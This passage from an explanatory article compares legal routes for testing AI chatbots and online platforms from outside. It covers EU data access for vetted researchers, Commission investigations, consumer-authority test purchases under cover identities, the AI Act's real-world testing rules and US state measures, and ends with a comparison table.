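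A vetted researcher could answer questions that test accounts can't, such as where OpenAI's system for alerting parents fails. She could ask how many conversations the software had flagged among European users, how many of those a reviewer had read, and how many had led to an alert. For a platform such as Facebook, she could ask how many people saw harmful ads before it removed them.

The procedure is slow, as the regulator may take up to 80 working days to decide on a request. The company can then ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. The researcher also has to know what to ask for, and the answer may not be in any existing file, for example if OpenAI has never recorded how often ChatGPT encouraged self-harm.

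Article 40 requires a company to share information it already holds, but it does not give researchers permission to run test accounts. A persona test creates new information by deceiving the company about who is typing. Article 40 does not oblige OpenAI to accept an account for an invented 13-year-old or prevent it from closing one. It also does not create a defence to any crime.

A separate part of Article 40 gives researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to publicly visible data on large platforms. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. One of its objections was that X's terms banned eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically, so a company's contract can't always override the law. This right is much more useful for studying X than ChatGPT, because posts on X are public and most chatbot conversations are private.

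### Inspectors and undercover shoppers

The Digital Services Act gives the European Commission broader powers than researchers have. The Commission can demand documents, interview staff and inspect a large platform's offices. It can order the company to explain its algorithms or give access to them, and it can appoint outside experts to help. It can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. With these powers, the Commission can get records that no outside auditor could get by pretending to be a user, but the process can be slow. It opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later.

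The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the API or to the source code. Enforcement began in August 2026. The Commission would need to test the website as well, since the public product may behave differently from the model accessed through the API.

Consumer law is more promising for a test of the public product. Regulation 2017/2394 sets minimum powers for the national authorities that enforce EU consumer law. Under Article 9, these include the power to make test purchases, "where necessary, under a cover identity", and to inspect, study or test what the authority has bought. This is the closest European law comes to officially permitting a sock-puppet account.

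An Irish consumer authority that doubted OpenAI's promise to warn parents could buy a subscription under an invented name, link it to an account for an invented child, and wait to see whether an alert arrived. If none did, the authority could argue that OpenAI had misled its customers, which EU consumer law forbids. The authority would not need OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI would have no list of test accounts to treat better than the rest. It is less clear whether opening a free account counts as a purchase.

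Regulators already use this method on online shops. In July 2025 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, had not done enough to keep illegal products off its site. Part of the evidence came from a mystery-shopping exercise, which found that customers were very likely to come across unsafe goods such as baby toys and small electronics. The Commission brought that case under the Digital Services Act rather than Article 9. Toys are also easier to test than chatbots, because a laboratory can measure whether a part is small enough to choke a baby, while officials may disagree about whether a reply encouraged an eating disorder.

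Campaign groups can't use Article 9 themselves, but the same regulation lets EU countries and the Commission authorise consumer organisations to send formal alerts about suspected violations. Such an organisation could pass on the results of a small test, and the authority could then repeat the test under a cover identity. The group would still carry the legal risk of the first test.

### The AI Act's tests in the real world

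Article 60 of the AI Act, which covers testing "in real world conditions", is for developers rather than outside auditors. It lets a company test certain high-risk systems on real people before putting them on the market. These systems include software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets benefits.

The company must send a test plan to the national authority that supervises AI products. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan usually counts as approved, but some countries may require an explicit decision. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. Participants must give informed consent, and they can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. The police can sometimes test without first asking for consent if asking would defeat the purpose of the test, but the test must then have no negative effect on the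 people involved.

The company must also be able to reverse or disregard whatever the system decides, which is the main protection against lasting harm. If a new program rejects a qualified applicant during a test, the employer has to be able to ignore the rejection and consider her anyway. This kind of test resembles a hospital's silent trial, except that people may act on the system's decisions as long as they can undo them. Some harms are harder to undo, such as the distress a chatbot causes by sending someone a cruel message.

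These rules would have prohibited the Zurich experiment on Reddit, had they applied to it, because the forum's members never consented. They would also be a sensible model for ethical tests by outsiders where consent doesn't spoil the result. But they don't give outsiders access to the system, and they apply before release rather than to products already in use. The public may not learn that a test took place, because only the authorities can see the company's entry in the EU register unless the company agrees to publish it.

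Article 60 took effect on 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest, but it did not propose postponing Article 60.

### Little protection in American states

A review of US state measures on frontier AI (the most powerful models) found in August 2026 that none contained a safe harbour for security research. These measures mostly concern what developers must do. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects some employees who warn about dangers. An engineer at an AI company may therefore have legal protection when she reports a flaw, while a graduate student who finds the same flaw from outside has none.

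As introduced in 2025, another California bill, SB 813, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm its models caused. The certifying bodies might have tested products thoroughly, but the bill would not have protected someone who tested a chatbot without the company's invitation.

US officials, including state attorneys general, can run covert tests themselves, as GAO did with its invented attackers. When New Mexico sued Meta in 2023, the state's evidence included accounts that investigators had opened in the names of invented children. Such tests can lead directly to a lawsuit, but an elected attorney general decides which companies to investigate.

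Since the late 1980s, a federal programme under American housing law has given grants to private fair-housing groups, which use some of the money to send undercover testers to landlords. A government could fund outside groups to test chatbots or hiring software in the same way. It would also need to protect these testers from lawsuits because, unlike testers who visit landlords, they would have accepted a contract that forbids the test.

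### Choosing a legal route

| Route | Who runs the test or research | Harms covered | Speed | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British testing defence | Testers whom a minister authorises | Illegal sexual material, including some text | Not available until ministers make regulations | Depends on the conditions |
| EU data access | Vetted researchers, using the company's records | Broad risks from the largest services | Months for each request | Personal data and trade secrets, but not the results |
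| Commission investigation | Officials and experts they appoint | Breaches of EU law on platforms or AI models | Often years | Most evidence during the case |
| Test purchase under a cover identity | National consumer authorities | Breaches of consumer law, such as false promises | Potentially days | The tester's identity |
| AI Act real-world test | The developer | Risks from certain high-risk systems before release | About a month for approval | The register entry, unless the company publishes it |

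Researchers with access under Article 40 are the most independent in the table, because they have to publish their results and neither the company nor a minister chooses their questions. But they have to accept the company's records as given. A consumer authority can check those records against what the product does, but it may keep its findings private while it negotiates with the company.

The British defence is narrow but valuable, because it covers the material that carries the greatest legal risk for other testers. It should not become the model for every harm. A researcher testing whether a chatbot gives bad diet advice commits no crime and so needs no defence, and requiring her to apply to a minister first would only delay her work.

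Two of the European routes would work well together. A consumer authority could open 50 pairs of parent and child accounts under cover identities and record which parents received a warning. A vetted researcher could then use Article 40 to find out how often the same failure had affected real families in the EU.
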